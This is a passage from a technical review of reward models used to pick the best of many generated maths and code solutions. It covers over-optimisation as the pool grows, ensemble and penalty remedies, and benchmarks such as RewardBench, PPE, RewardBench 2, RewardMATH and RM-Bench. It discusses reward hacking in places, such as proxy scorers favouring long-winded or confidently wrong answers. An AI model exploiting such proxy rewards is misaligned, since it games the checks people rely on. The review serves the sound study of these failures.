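In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues examined how reward models fail on MATH-500. As n grew, a newly drawn wrong solution more often replaced a correct one as the top choice, and this happened more with reward models than with majority voting. On most problems, the highest-scoring wrong solution had an answer that appeared fewer than five times in the pool.

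They suggest that reward models learn from a narrow set of solutions and misjudge unusual ones. This is plausible, but the rarity of the highest-scoring wrong answers is weak evidence for it. If a pool contains many different wrong answers that each appear once or twice, the highest-scoring one will often be rare even if the reward model treats common and rare answers alike.

The effect of sampling temperature also supports this explanation. Raising the temperature, which makes solutions more varied, reduced best-of-n accuracy, while majority voting and pass@n stayed stable over most of the range. Best-of-n also did worse than majority voting on easy problems and better on hard ones. On easy problems most candidates are already correct, but best-of-n still fails if the reward model gives one incorrect candidate the highest score.

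### What ensembles fixed

One remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. The rule for combining the scores matters, as this invented example with five reward models shows.

| Candidate | Scores | Mean | Median | Lowest | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
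| Wrong | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

The mean selects the wrong candidate because one reward model greatly overrates it. The other three rules select the right one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) makes the same objection to the mean. Taking the lowest score protects against this error as long as at least one reward model does not overrate the candidate.

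In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how different the members of a reward-model ensemble need to be. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons, but two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different candidates first out of 16 more than half the time.

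Ensembles of five reward models were more reliable than single models, and they worked best when each member was pretrained separately. They did not eliminate over-optimisation, because sometimes all five made the same mistake. In one case, every member gave a high score to a long-winded reply that did not answer the user. The tasks were summarising and chat, but the same problem could arise in mathematics if all the members learned from the same faulty labels.

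Training several models from scratch takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by giving one shared network several output layers and taking the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that ensemble members with so much in common will probably share more errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest score worked worse than the other ways of combining scores they tried.

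### Newer ways to limit the decline

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n can lose accuracy once n passes a critical value. They propose a selection method that limits how far the chosen answers can move from the generator's usual output, and prove that its performance does not decline as n grows. On GSM8K, the method's accuracy held steady at values of n where ordinary best-of-n declined.

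*From Curiosity to Caution*, by Yu, Wu and Block (2026), penalises unusual solutions individually. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal state on typical solutions. Its predictions are worse on unusual ones, so the method subtracts the prediction error from the reward score. The researchers tested this on solutions from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with up to 512 candidates per problem.

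| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| Reward score minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring the reward score | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. But choosing the most typical solution and ignoring the reward score worked almost as well there, and better on MATH-500. Much of the benefit may therefore come from favouring typical solutions, as a majority vote does. The GSM8K results are the more useful evidence, because the MATH-500 scores are far below those of the small generators in Gan and colleagues' study, which had a pass@1 of at least 43.6 per cent.

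Another approach, soft best-of-n, relies less on the single highest score. It picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the candidate's reward score. A λ of 0 makes all candidates equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 2, a candidate that scores half a point more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that soft best-of-n helps modestly in robot control, where overrated candidates are also picked more often as n grows.

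Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer an algorithm that finds the best n or λ from examples whose true quality is known. The algorithm relies on a theorem that, as n grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. This holds if solutions become more likely to be correct as their score rises to some level and less likely above it, but it does not hold for every reward model. Suppose the only correct solutions have scores in the top 0.01 per cent or between the top 10 and top 1 per cent. Accuracy would be 9 per cent with one candidate, 70 per cent with 20, 10 per cent with 1,000 and almost 100 per cent with 100,000. This case is extreme, but it shows that a single measured peak does not rule out a later rise.

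### Whether reasoning reward models still level off

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reason about a solution before scoring it. The model checks the steps in order, then works backwards from the answer to see whether it meets the problem's conditions. It can run Python code to check calculations. The researchers compared it with other reward models on candidate pools of three sizes.

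| Reward model | GSM8K, n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 | MATH-500, n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic-Verifier-Qwen3-4B | 93.0% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 94.5% | 94.7% | 95.4% | 65.2% | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-PRM | 90.0% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 91.5% | 54.6% | 56.4% | 55.4% |
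| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 70.0% | 66.3% | 62.5% | 38.8% | 36.0% | 33.8% |

Many reward models still level off as more candidates are drawn, and some decline. The reasoning model was still improving on MATH-500 at 128 candidates. It also rose from 46.7 to 53.3 per cent on AIME 2024, but that is only two more problems out of 30. Reasoning alone was not enough, since the general-purpose reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Think stayed at about 72 per cent on MATH-500 between 64 and 128 candidates. It is unknown whether the improvement would continue into the thousands of candidates, where Brown and colleagues saw the widest gap.

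Whether accuracy rises or falls as more candidates are drawn can also depend on the problems. With EurusPRM-Stage1, accuracy fell on MATH-500 and GSM8K but rose from 20.0 to 26.7 per cent on AIME 2024. That gain is only two problems, but a larger pool should help more where correct solutions are rare.

Other recent selectors have good results, but only at a single pool size, which leaves the question open. Toshniwal and colleagues used a small selector, trained on mathematics, to choose among eight solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B. On the 2025 HMMT contest, it raised accuracy from 40.4 to 56.3 per cent, close to the maximum possible of 56.7. But it was trained on lists of at most 16 candidates, so selecting from a pool of hundreds would require a different procedure. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports an increase from 71.5 to 90.0 per cent on the AIME, also without showing how accuracy changes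 with n.

### Reporting a curve

Testing at a single value of n can even rank two reward models in the wrong order. In Zhang and colleagues' results on MATH-500, Math-Shepherd was 1.4 points ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 32 candidates and 3.6 points behind at 128. The 1.4-point lead may be due to chance, but a benchmark that reported only best-of-32 would not have shown the larger gap at 128.

A benchmark should report accuracy at n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the largest number of candidates a user might realistically draw. Doubling n makes sense because the strength of selection grows with log n. The same graph should show pass@n and, for mathematics, majority voting on the same candidates. If best-of-n levels off while pass@n keeps rising, a better reward model could still help, but if both level off, the generator has to improve.

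Researchers who want to recommend a particular n should choose it using problems outside the test set. The highest score on a test curve is partly due to luck, and reporting it as the reward model's score assumes that researchers could have picked that n before seeing the results.

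## Does a high score on a reward-model benchmark predict better reranking?

Plotting a reward model's accuracy against n requires many solutions to every problem and a reward score for each one. A reward-model benchmark takes much less work because its makers have already collected and labelled the answers. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on an average 8-billion-parameter reward model. This easier test is useful only if reward models that score well on it also choose well from real candidate pools.

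### The first RewardBench

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Each of its 2,985 items pairs a better answer to a prompt with a worse one. The items cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and the reasoning section consists of mathematics and code.

The 447 mathematics pairs use problems from PRM800K, the step-labelled dataset from the 2023 OpenAI study. In each pair, the better answer is the reference solution and the worse one is a wrong solution by a language model. The code pairs compare a correct program with a buggy one for the same 164 HumanEval problems in each of six programming languages. The resulting 984 comparisons therefore carry less independent information than comparisons on 984 different problems would.

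ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 ranked first in the paper, with 89.0 per cent overall and 97.3 per cent on reasoning. The reasoning score is weak evidence that the model could check mathematics. The stylistic cues described earlier are especially strong in the mathematics pairs, and a reward model could pass most of these pairs by preferring textbook style. Later benchmarks such as RewardMATH and RM-Bench try to remove these cues.

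Scores this high also leave little room to compare the best reward models. If ArmoRM had the same error rate in mathematics and code, it failed about 12 mathematics pairs and 27 code pairs, and another model could overtake it by getting a few more pairs right. Developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the first and second versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for reward models built by others than for their own, which they interpreted as a possible sign of such tuning.

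### Testing on what a generator really writes

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of chatbot answers that 6,120 people voted on at the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. The other, which is closer to reranking, tests correctness on five existing benchmarks: MATH, MBPP-Plus (the enlarged MBPP), two sets of multiple-choice questions and a test of following instructions.

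The researchers built the correctness part as follows:

1. They drew up to 500 prompts from each benchmark and had a generator write 32 responses to each.
2. They repeated this with four generators: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.
3. The benchmark's own checker marked every response right or wrong.
4. They removed prompts with less than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent correct responses, with exceptions for benchmarks that have very few valid options.
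5. They sampled up to 128 of the remaining prompts per generator and benchmark, which left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses.

PPE's filter removes pools in which the choice hardly matters and those in which the few correct answers are probably lucky guesses. With 32 responses per prompt, each prompt that passes has between 4 and 28 correct ones, so pass@32 is 100 per cent. A PPE score is therefore not the accuracy a system would reach on all of MATH. The filter also excludes the hardest cases, in which the reward model has to find one or two correct solutions among many wrong ones.

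For each reward model, Frick and colleagues plot best-of-n accuracy from 1 to 32 candidates and report the highest point, the value at 32 and an error measure. They define the error as the squared difference between the correctness of the chosen response and that of the best available one, averaged over all values of n. Since correctness is either 0 or 1, the difference is 1 when the reward model misses an available correct response and 0 otherwise. The error therefore simplifies to the average distance below the ceiling:

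$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{n=1}^{32}\big(\text{pass@}n - \text{best-of-}n\big)$$

Athene-RM-70B, the strongest reward model in the study, averaged 9.3 points below perfect selection on Gemma's responses and 13.1 points below on Claude 3 Haiku's.

PPE also has a simpler test that LLM judges can take. It draws five pairs of one right and one wrong response from each pool. The table shows how often some of the reward models preferred the right one.

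| Reward model | MATH pairs | MBPP-Plus pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 68% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 44% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 71% | 54% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 52% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68% | 74% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 65% | 49% |
| Always choosing the longer response | 50% | 31% |

ArmoRM scored 97.3 per cent on RewardBench's reasoning section, but it was right on 71 per cent of the mathematics pairs and only 54 per cent of the code pairs. Several other reward models were close to chance on code, and InternLM2-7B-Reward did worse than chance there, although it was second to Athene-RM-70B on mathematics.

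The last row of the table is a control that always prefers the longer answer. It was right on 31 per cent of the code pairs, so a rule that always chose the shorter program would have been right on about 69 per cent. That is as often as Athene-RM-70B and more often than every other reward model except OffsetBias. The prompt may partly explain these results. The generators' programs were nearly identical at first, so the researchers asked for comments explaining each part of the code, which made the programs longer and more varied. Reward models that favour thorough explanations may have picked well-commented programs that were wrong.

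Many of the best-of-n curves for MBPP-Plus fell as n grew, which is the over-optimisation described in the previous section. The size of the fall depended on the generator. Averaged over all five benchmarks, InternLM2-7B-Reward's score dropped from a peak of 56.5 per cent to 46.2 per cent at 32 candidates when Claude 3 Haiku generated the responses, but only from 60.8 to 58.1 per cent when Llama-3-8B-Instruct did.

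How well a reward model does can depend heavily on how the candidates were constructed. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was good at finding the best MBPP+ program in the NVIDIA study described earlier, but it did no better than chance on PPE's pairs, which come from the same problems. PPE uses the errors a generator happened to make, so a reward model that can rank NVIDIA's deliberately varied programs may still be useless for reranking the programs a generator ordinarily produces.

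### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues wanted to know which benchmark scores predict success in training a generator, so they trained one with each of nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they built a training set by pairing the response it ranked highest for each prompt with a lower-ranked one.

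The researchers trained a copy of the generator on each set with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In September 2024, the nine resulting models went onto Chatbot Arena, where users compared anonymous answers and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

Of the nine models, the one trained with Athene-RM-70B had the highest rating, 1216, and the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had the lowest, 1172. On the usual Elo scale, the first would win about 56 per cent of votes against the second. The original generator was rated 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect.

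Reward models that ranked higher on RewardBench tended to produce generators that people rated lower. Accuracy on PPE's human-preference pairs predicted these ratings best, with a reported correlation of 0.77. Among the correctness tests, accuracy on the MATH pairs was the best predictor, with a reported correlation of about 0.75, compared with about 0.4 for the MBPP-Plus pairs.

These numbers are very uncertain because they come from only nine reward models. With nine points, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried 12 measures in 12 domains, and the highest of so many correlations is partly luck. Four of the researchers had helped to develop the Athene reward models, which came first and second. However, the voters could not see which model wrote which answer.

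The experiment is also only indirect evidence about reranking, because it measured human preference after training. A reward model that trains a generator people prefer does not necessarily pick more correct solutions. It was sensible to test only reward models with high RewardBench scores, since developers choose among those, but this restriction tends to weaken any correlation. The result is a good reason not to choose a reward model for training by its RewardBench rank, but a separate test is needed to determine whether RewardBench predicts best-of-n accuracy.

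### Best-of-n lists in RMB

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *RMB*, though not on competition problems. Their benchmark contains pairs of responses as well as lists in which the reward model must score one winning response above each of two or more losing ones. GPT-4 supplied the labels by grading each response.

The researchers then had reward models choose the best of five responses on three outside benchmarks of general ability, helpfulness and safety. Scores on the lists generally predicted how the reward models ranked on this task better than scores on the pairs did, and RewardBench scores predicted the ranking poorly. This fits the earlier point that reranking depends on which responses rank highest. But GPT-4's labels matched human judgement on only 75 to 78 per cent of a sample, and the results may not carry over to problems with a definite answer.

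### RewardBench 2 and 113 reward models

The largest test of this kind comes from Malik and colleagues. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and each prompt comes with one right answer among four. About 70 per cent of the prompts are unpublished questions people had asked chatbots.

| Domain | Items | What the reward model has to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors |
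| Precise instruction following | 160 | An answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | A correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | The right decision to help or refuse |
| Focus | 495 | An answer to the question that was asked |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers over any wrong one |

The mathematics items range from school geometry to university calculus and include some physics and chemistry, so they are not contest problems. To create them, the researchers had eight models write five solutions to each question. None of the benchmark's six domains is code. The overall score is the plain average of the six, so five sixths of it comes from domains other than mathematics.

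A model with a high overall score can still have a weaker mathematics score. In the 2025 paper, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came first with 84.1 per cent overall but scored 77.6 on mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, came fifth with 79.5 overall but scored 89.8 on mathematics. The mathematics section has 183 items, which gives a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the 12-point difference is probably real. Skywork's related model based on Qwen3-8B scored 77.0 on mathematics, one item fewer than the Llama-based model.

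RewardBench 2 tested whether its scores predict reranking performance on seven other benchmarks. These included GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+, along with tests of general reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. A reward model's overall RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with its average best-of-16 result.

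The mathematics domain was an especially good predictor of results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+. HumanEval+ is the study's only evidence about code, and it suggests that a mathematics score can partly substitute for a missing code score. However, InternLM2-7B-Reward was near the top on mathematics pairs and at the bottom on code in PPE, which is a reason for caution. Both findings can be true if very weak reward models are bad at everything while competent ones have different strengths.

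### Why the scores predict training less well

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their own reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the reward model scores new responses throughout training. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 per cent on nine tasks. The table shows six of the reward models. Tulu and Skywork are the two preference datasets used to train them.

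| Reward model's starting point and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Generator after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both sets | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, both sets | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork only | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu only | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu only, higher learning rate | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, the weakest model | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

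The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best reranker of the 17, but training with it barely improved the generator. Across all 17, the correlation between the benchmark score and the result of training is about 0.72, but this includes three very weak models, because the researchers deliberately trained some on reversed preferences. Without those three, the correlation is about −0.72.

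The researchers give two reasons. First, beyond a modest standard, a better benchmark score made no difference to training results. Nine reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the generator to between 59.5 and 60.7 per cent. Second, training suffered when the reward model and the generator had different origins. The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but brought the generator to only 54.5 to 56.4 per cent. The two trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, also did worse than the nine.

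This account fits the data, and the gap remained when the researchers changed a main training setting. But all three mismatched reward models had the same starting point, so the experiment tests only one mismatch. The account also doesn't explain why a mismatch hurts training but not reranking. A reward model may reliably score the responses a generator writes at first but not those it learns to write during training. This problem wouldn't arise in best-of-n reranking, where the generator never changes.

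The scale of the scores can also matter in training. Malik and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which found that training depends on how much the reward varies among a generator's responses, as well as on accuracy. Dividing every score by 100 would leave each best-of-n choice the same but give a learning algorithm much smaller differences to learn from.

For training, they advise using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new reward model from one's own generator, instead of downloading the high-scoring model. For reranking, the downloaded model may be fine. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among Tulu's responses.

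### Choosing between good reward models

The correlation of 0.87 was calculated across 113 reward models of widely varying strength, and it is easy to predict that a very bad one will rerank badly. Someone choosing a reward model has usually ruled out the very bad ones already, and the correlation does not show that the benchmark can pick the better of two good ones.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that reranking results rise in a straight line with benchmark scores, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. If the correlation is r in the full group, then in a subgroup whose scores are only u times as spread out it is:

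$$r_u = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If both quantities are also roughly normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two reward models is the better reranker with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Starting from 0.87, the two formulas give the following.

| Spread of benchmark scores | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer reranks better |
|---|---|---|
| Full group | 0.87 | 84% |
| Half as wide | 0.66 | 73% |
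| A quarter as wide | 0.40 | 63% |

The 17 reward models behave much as the formula predicts. Their benchmark scores and best-of-16 results have a correlation of 0.91. Leaving out the three weakest models reduces the spread of benchmark scores to 36 per cent of its original value. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.62 for the remaining 14, and the actual correlation is 0.65.

Malik and colleagues also list these 17 models' scores on other benchmarks, so readers can compare how well each benchmark predicts best-of-16 results.

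| Benchmark | Correlation, all 17 | Without the three weakest |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human-preference pairs | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 |

Across all 17 reward models, all four benchmarks have very high correlations, and the first RewardBench's is slightly higher than its successor's. Among the 14 competent reward models, however, the first RewardBench has the lowest correlation of the four. A high correlation over a wide range of reward models therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because an easy benchmark with stylistic shortcuts can achieve one too.

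The order of the four is less certain than the general pattern. With 14 reward models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. PPE's correctness part may also have had an advantage, since it shares MATH and the instruction-following test with the reranking experiment.

A reward model can have a higher overall benchmark score and still be worse at reranking. The two models trained only on Skywork data scored 67.1 and 65.8 on RewardBench 2 but only 50.0 and 49.2 in best-of-16, while four trained only on Tulu data scored 59 to 60 on the benchmark and 51.2 to 53.6 in best-of-16. Skywork data mostly helps with the safety and focus domains. In the researchers' best models of each kind, it raised focus from 71.3 to 93.7 per cent while factuality fell from 74.3 to 62.9. Of the six domains, factuality had the strongest correlation with reranking, and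 focus had one of the weaker ones. The mathematics score is the first one to check when choosing a reward model for mathematics.

The choice of generator also limits how far the result generalizes. Malik and colleagues tried three stronger generators, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and rejected them because too many of their 16 responses were correct. With those generators, even the results on different reranking tasks no longer correlated with each other. Using a weaker generator was a reasonable way to get a clear signal, but it means the 0.87 applies to a generator that was already weak in 2025. The same reward models might rank differently on harder problems, where a strong generator makes subtler mistakes.

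Evidence from 2026 gives little reason to be more confident that a high benchmark score predicts better reranking. In the Themis study described earlier, Athene-RM-70B did well on the code-correctness pairs but badly on the pools of contest programs.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether scores on a benchmark of individual users' preferences predict how well reward models perform in later use. It reports a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO training, and describes the benchmark as a faithful predictor. These correlations are higher than those for the two earlier benchmarks in the comparison, but the study ranks only six reward models. With so few models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The narrow error margins reported for each model's accuracy do not remove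 this problem. The study also used a generator with only half a billion parameters and included no mathematics or code problems, so it neither confirms nor refutes the result for RewardBench 2.

A benchmark score is a reasonable way to discard poor reward models, especially if it comes from the relevant domain and a single generator's responses. To choose among the rest, developers need to rerank solutions to a few hundred problems, sampled from the generator they plan to use. This takes more computing than a benchmark run, but every shortlisted reward model can score the same solutions, so a paired comparison can detect fairly small differences.

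## Why are reward models tested on hard subsets?

A hard subset is a part of a benchmark whose problems are difficult or whose wrong answers are hard to tell from the right ones. Researchers test reward models on hard subsets because choosing among a generator's answers makes little difference on easy problems. If a generator solves a problem in 95 per cent of its attempts, even a perfect reward model can improve on a random choice by only 5 percentage points.

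### How difficulty changes what selection can gain

Let p be the generator's pass@1 on one problem. If the n samples are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the headroom is:

$$H = 1-(1-p)^n-p$$

The table uses 16 sampled solutions and an imaginary reward model that accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of incorrect ones. The system picks a random accepted solution, or a random one of the 16 if the reward model rejects them all.

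| Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Headroom | Share of acceptances that are right | Accuracy after selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 69% | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 32% | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 8% | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Very easy and nearly impossible problems both test selection poorly. At a pass@1 of 0.01, 85 per cent of 16-sample pools contain no correct solution, so no reward model can select one. The headroom for selection is the chance that a pool contains a correct solution minus pass@1. For 16 samples, it is largest (0.78) when pass@1 is about 0.17. For 64 samples, it is largest when pass@1 is about 0.06, so bigger pools make harder problems useful. Whether a subset is hard therefore depends on the generator and the pool size.

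The same reward model accepts a larger share of wrong solutions on harder problems because more of the candidates are wrong. At a pass@1 of 0.05, 1,000 solutions include 50 right ones and 950 wrong ones. The model accepts 45 of the right ones and 95 of the wrong ones, so only 45 of the 140 solutions it accepts are right. At a pass@1 of 0.5, 90 per cent of the solutions it accepts are right. To match that at 0.05, it would have to accept only about 0.5 per cent of wrong solutions instead of 10 per cent. Hard problems can therefore show that a model accepts too many wrong solutions, even when this hardly matters on easier problems.

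Reranking may improve results very little even when a benchmark's average pass@1 is well below 1. If a generator always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, the average is 0.5, but reranking cannot raise it.

Benchmark designers make a test harder mainly by choosing harder problems, using more wrong answers or ones closer to the correct answer, or giving the wrong answers a more attractive style.

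### Harder problems

Researchers often keep only the level 5 problems of MATH, or use a contest such as the AIME. For code, they can use the interview and competition tiers of APPS, where CodeT achieved a much smaller share of the possible improvement than it did on HumanEval.

*AceMath*, a paper from NVIDIA, shows how harder problems reveal differences between reward models. The researchers had eight generators each write eight solutions to every problem in seven sets, then randomly drew eight of each problem's 64 solutions for each reward model to choose from.

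| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice (pass@8) | 98.9% | 91.8% | 59.0% | 77.2% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.2% | 86.7% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.6% | 86.6% | 47.2% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 96.7% | 85.5% | 46.8% | 67.4% |
| Majority vote | 96.2% | 83.1% | 42.7% | 65.0% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 95.3% | 79.0% | 40.5% | 62.5% |
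| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95.6% | 74.2% | 39.1% | 62.3% |

The best and worst of the eight reward models in the study differ by only 2.1 points on GSM8K, compared with 12.6 on MATH-500 and 10.2 on OlympiadBench. Perfect selection beats the majority vote by 2.6 points on GSM8K, but by 8.7 on MATH-500 and 16.3 on OlympiadBench.

The pools favour some reward models for reasons other than skill at checking mathematics. They mix solutions from generators with 7 and 72 billion parameters, so a reward model could score higher by recognising the stronger generators' style. At least four of the eight generators also wrote solutions for the AceMath reward models' training data.

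The same team trained reward models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on increasing amounts of data. Models of every size kept improving on GSM8K. On OlympiadBench and the college-level sets, the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also improved, but those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion hardly did. A developer who tested only on GSM8K might wrongly conclude that more data could make up for a small model.

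### More wrong answers, and closer ones

RewardBench's mathematics subset pairs a textbook solution with a wrong solution written by a language model, so a reward model can rely on style to choose between them. RewardMATH, which Kim and colleagues built from MATH-500, instead compares a correct solution that GPT-4 has rewritten in more detail with nine wrong solutions for each problem, drawn from 14 language models.

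A reward model passes an item only if it scores the right solution above all nine wrong ones, so a tie counts as a failure. Kim and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit of 0.5 when the right solution ranks second and 0.33 when it ranks third. The strict rule is closer to best-of-n reranking.

*AceMath* lists scores on both benchmarks, some of them taken from the RewardMATH study.

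| Model | RewardBench, mathematics | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 22.2% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 94.4% | 17.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 72.5% | 26.0% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 68.9% |

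Most of the reward models in the original study scored about 30 per cent or less. The number of wrong answers explains only part of the fall. The new solutions were also much harder to tell apart in pairs, and the nine comparisons magnified the effect. If ArmoRM had won each comparison 98.7 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would have won all nine in 89 per cent of cases. It did so in only 20.5 per cent. If errors were independent, that result would imply a pairwise accuracy of 84 per cent. Real errors cluster on certain problems, so ArmoRM's true pairwise accuracy was probably lower still.

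Style may still affect RewardMATH scores, because all the right solutions are rewrites by one model, while the wrong ones come from many. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports scores between 5 and 7.3 per cent for four trained reward models, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Something in the solutions must have raised the rewards these models gave to wrong ones or lowered the rewards they gave to right ones.

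Kim and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark scores predict over-optimisation, in which stronger selection by a reward model lowers accuracy. They increased the strength of best-of-n selection on solutions from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and measured how far accuracy fell from its peak. Reward models with higher RewardMATH scores generally had smaller falls. RewardBench scores had no consistent relation to the falls, and Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, which ranked near the top of RewardBench, over-optimised quickly.

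A good RewardMATH score for its time did not guarantee useful reranking. InternLM2-7B-Reward came first in the original study with 37.3 per cent, which was high only compared with other weak reward models. In the AceMath tests, it did worse than majority voting on all seven problem sets.

The same team studied benchmark design more generally in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025). They recommend that right and wrong answers differ as little as possible except in correctness, that each item include many comparisons, and that the answers come from a variety of models. They also warn against designing a benchmark solely to predict over-optimisation, because the designs that predicted it best were worse at predicting some results of training.

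### Wrong answers in a better style

In *RM-Bench* (2024), Liu, Yao and colleagues used style to make the test harder. For each mathematics or code problem, they sampled several GPT-4o answers, checked them against reference answers or unit tests, and kept one right and one wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote both in plainer and shorter forms, so each answer has three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type.

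In one code problem, the program must return the integer closest to a given number, with halves rounded away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong program uses Python's built-in `round`, which turns 14.5 into 14. The longer versions of the wrong answer add a confident but false explanation that `round` does what the problem requires. A reward model that favours thorough explanations may score one of these higher than a short, correct program.

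Three versions of each answer give nine comparisons per problem, which the researchers divide into three levels:

- **Easy:** the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

The benchmark has 1,327 prompts, of which 529 are mathematics, 228 code, 441 safety and 129 chat. The table shows average accuracy over these four domains for some of the models tested. Guessing would score 50 per cent at every level.

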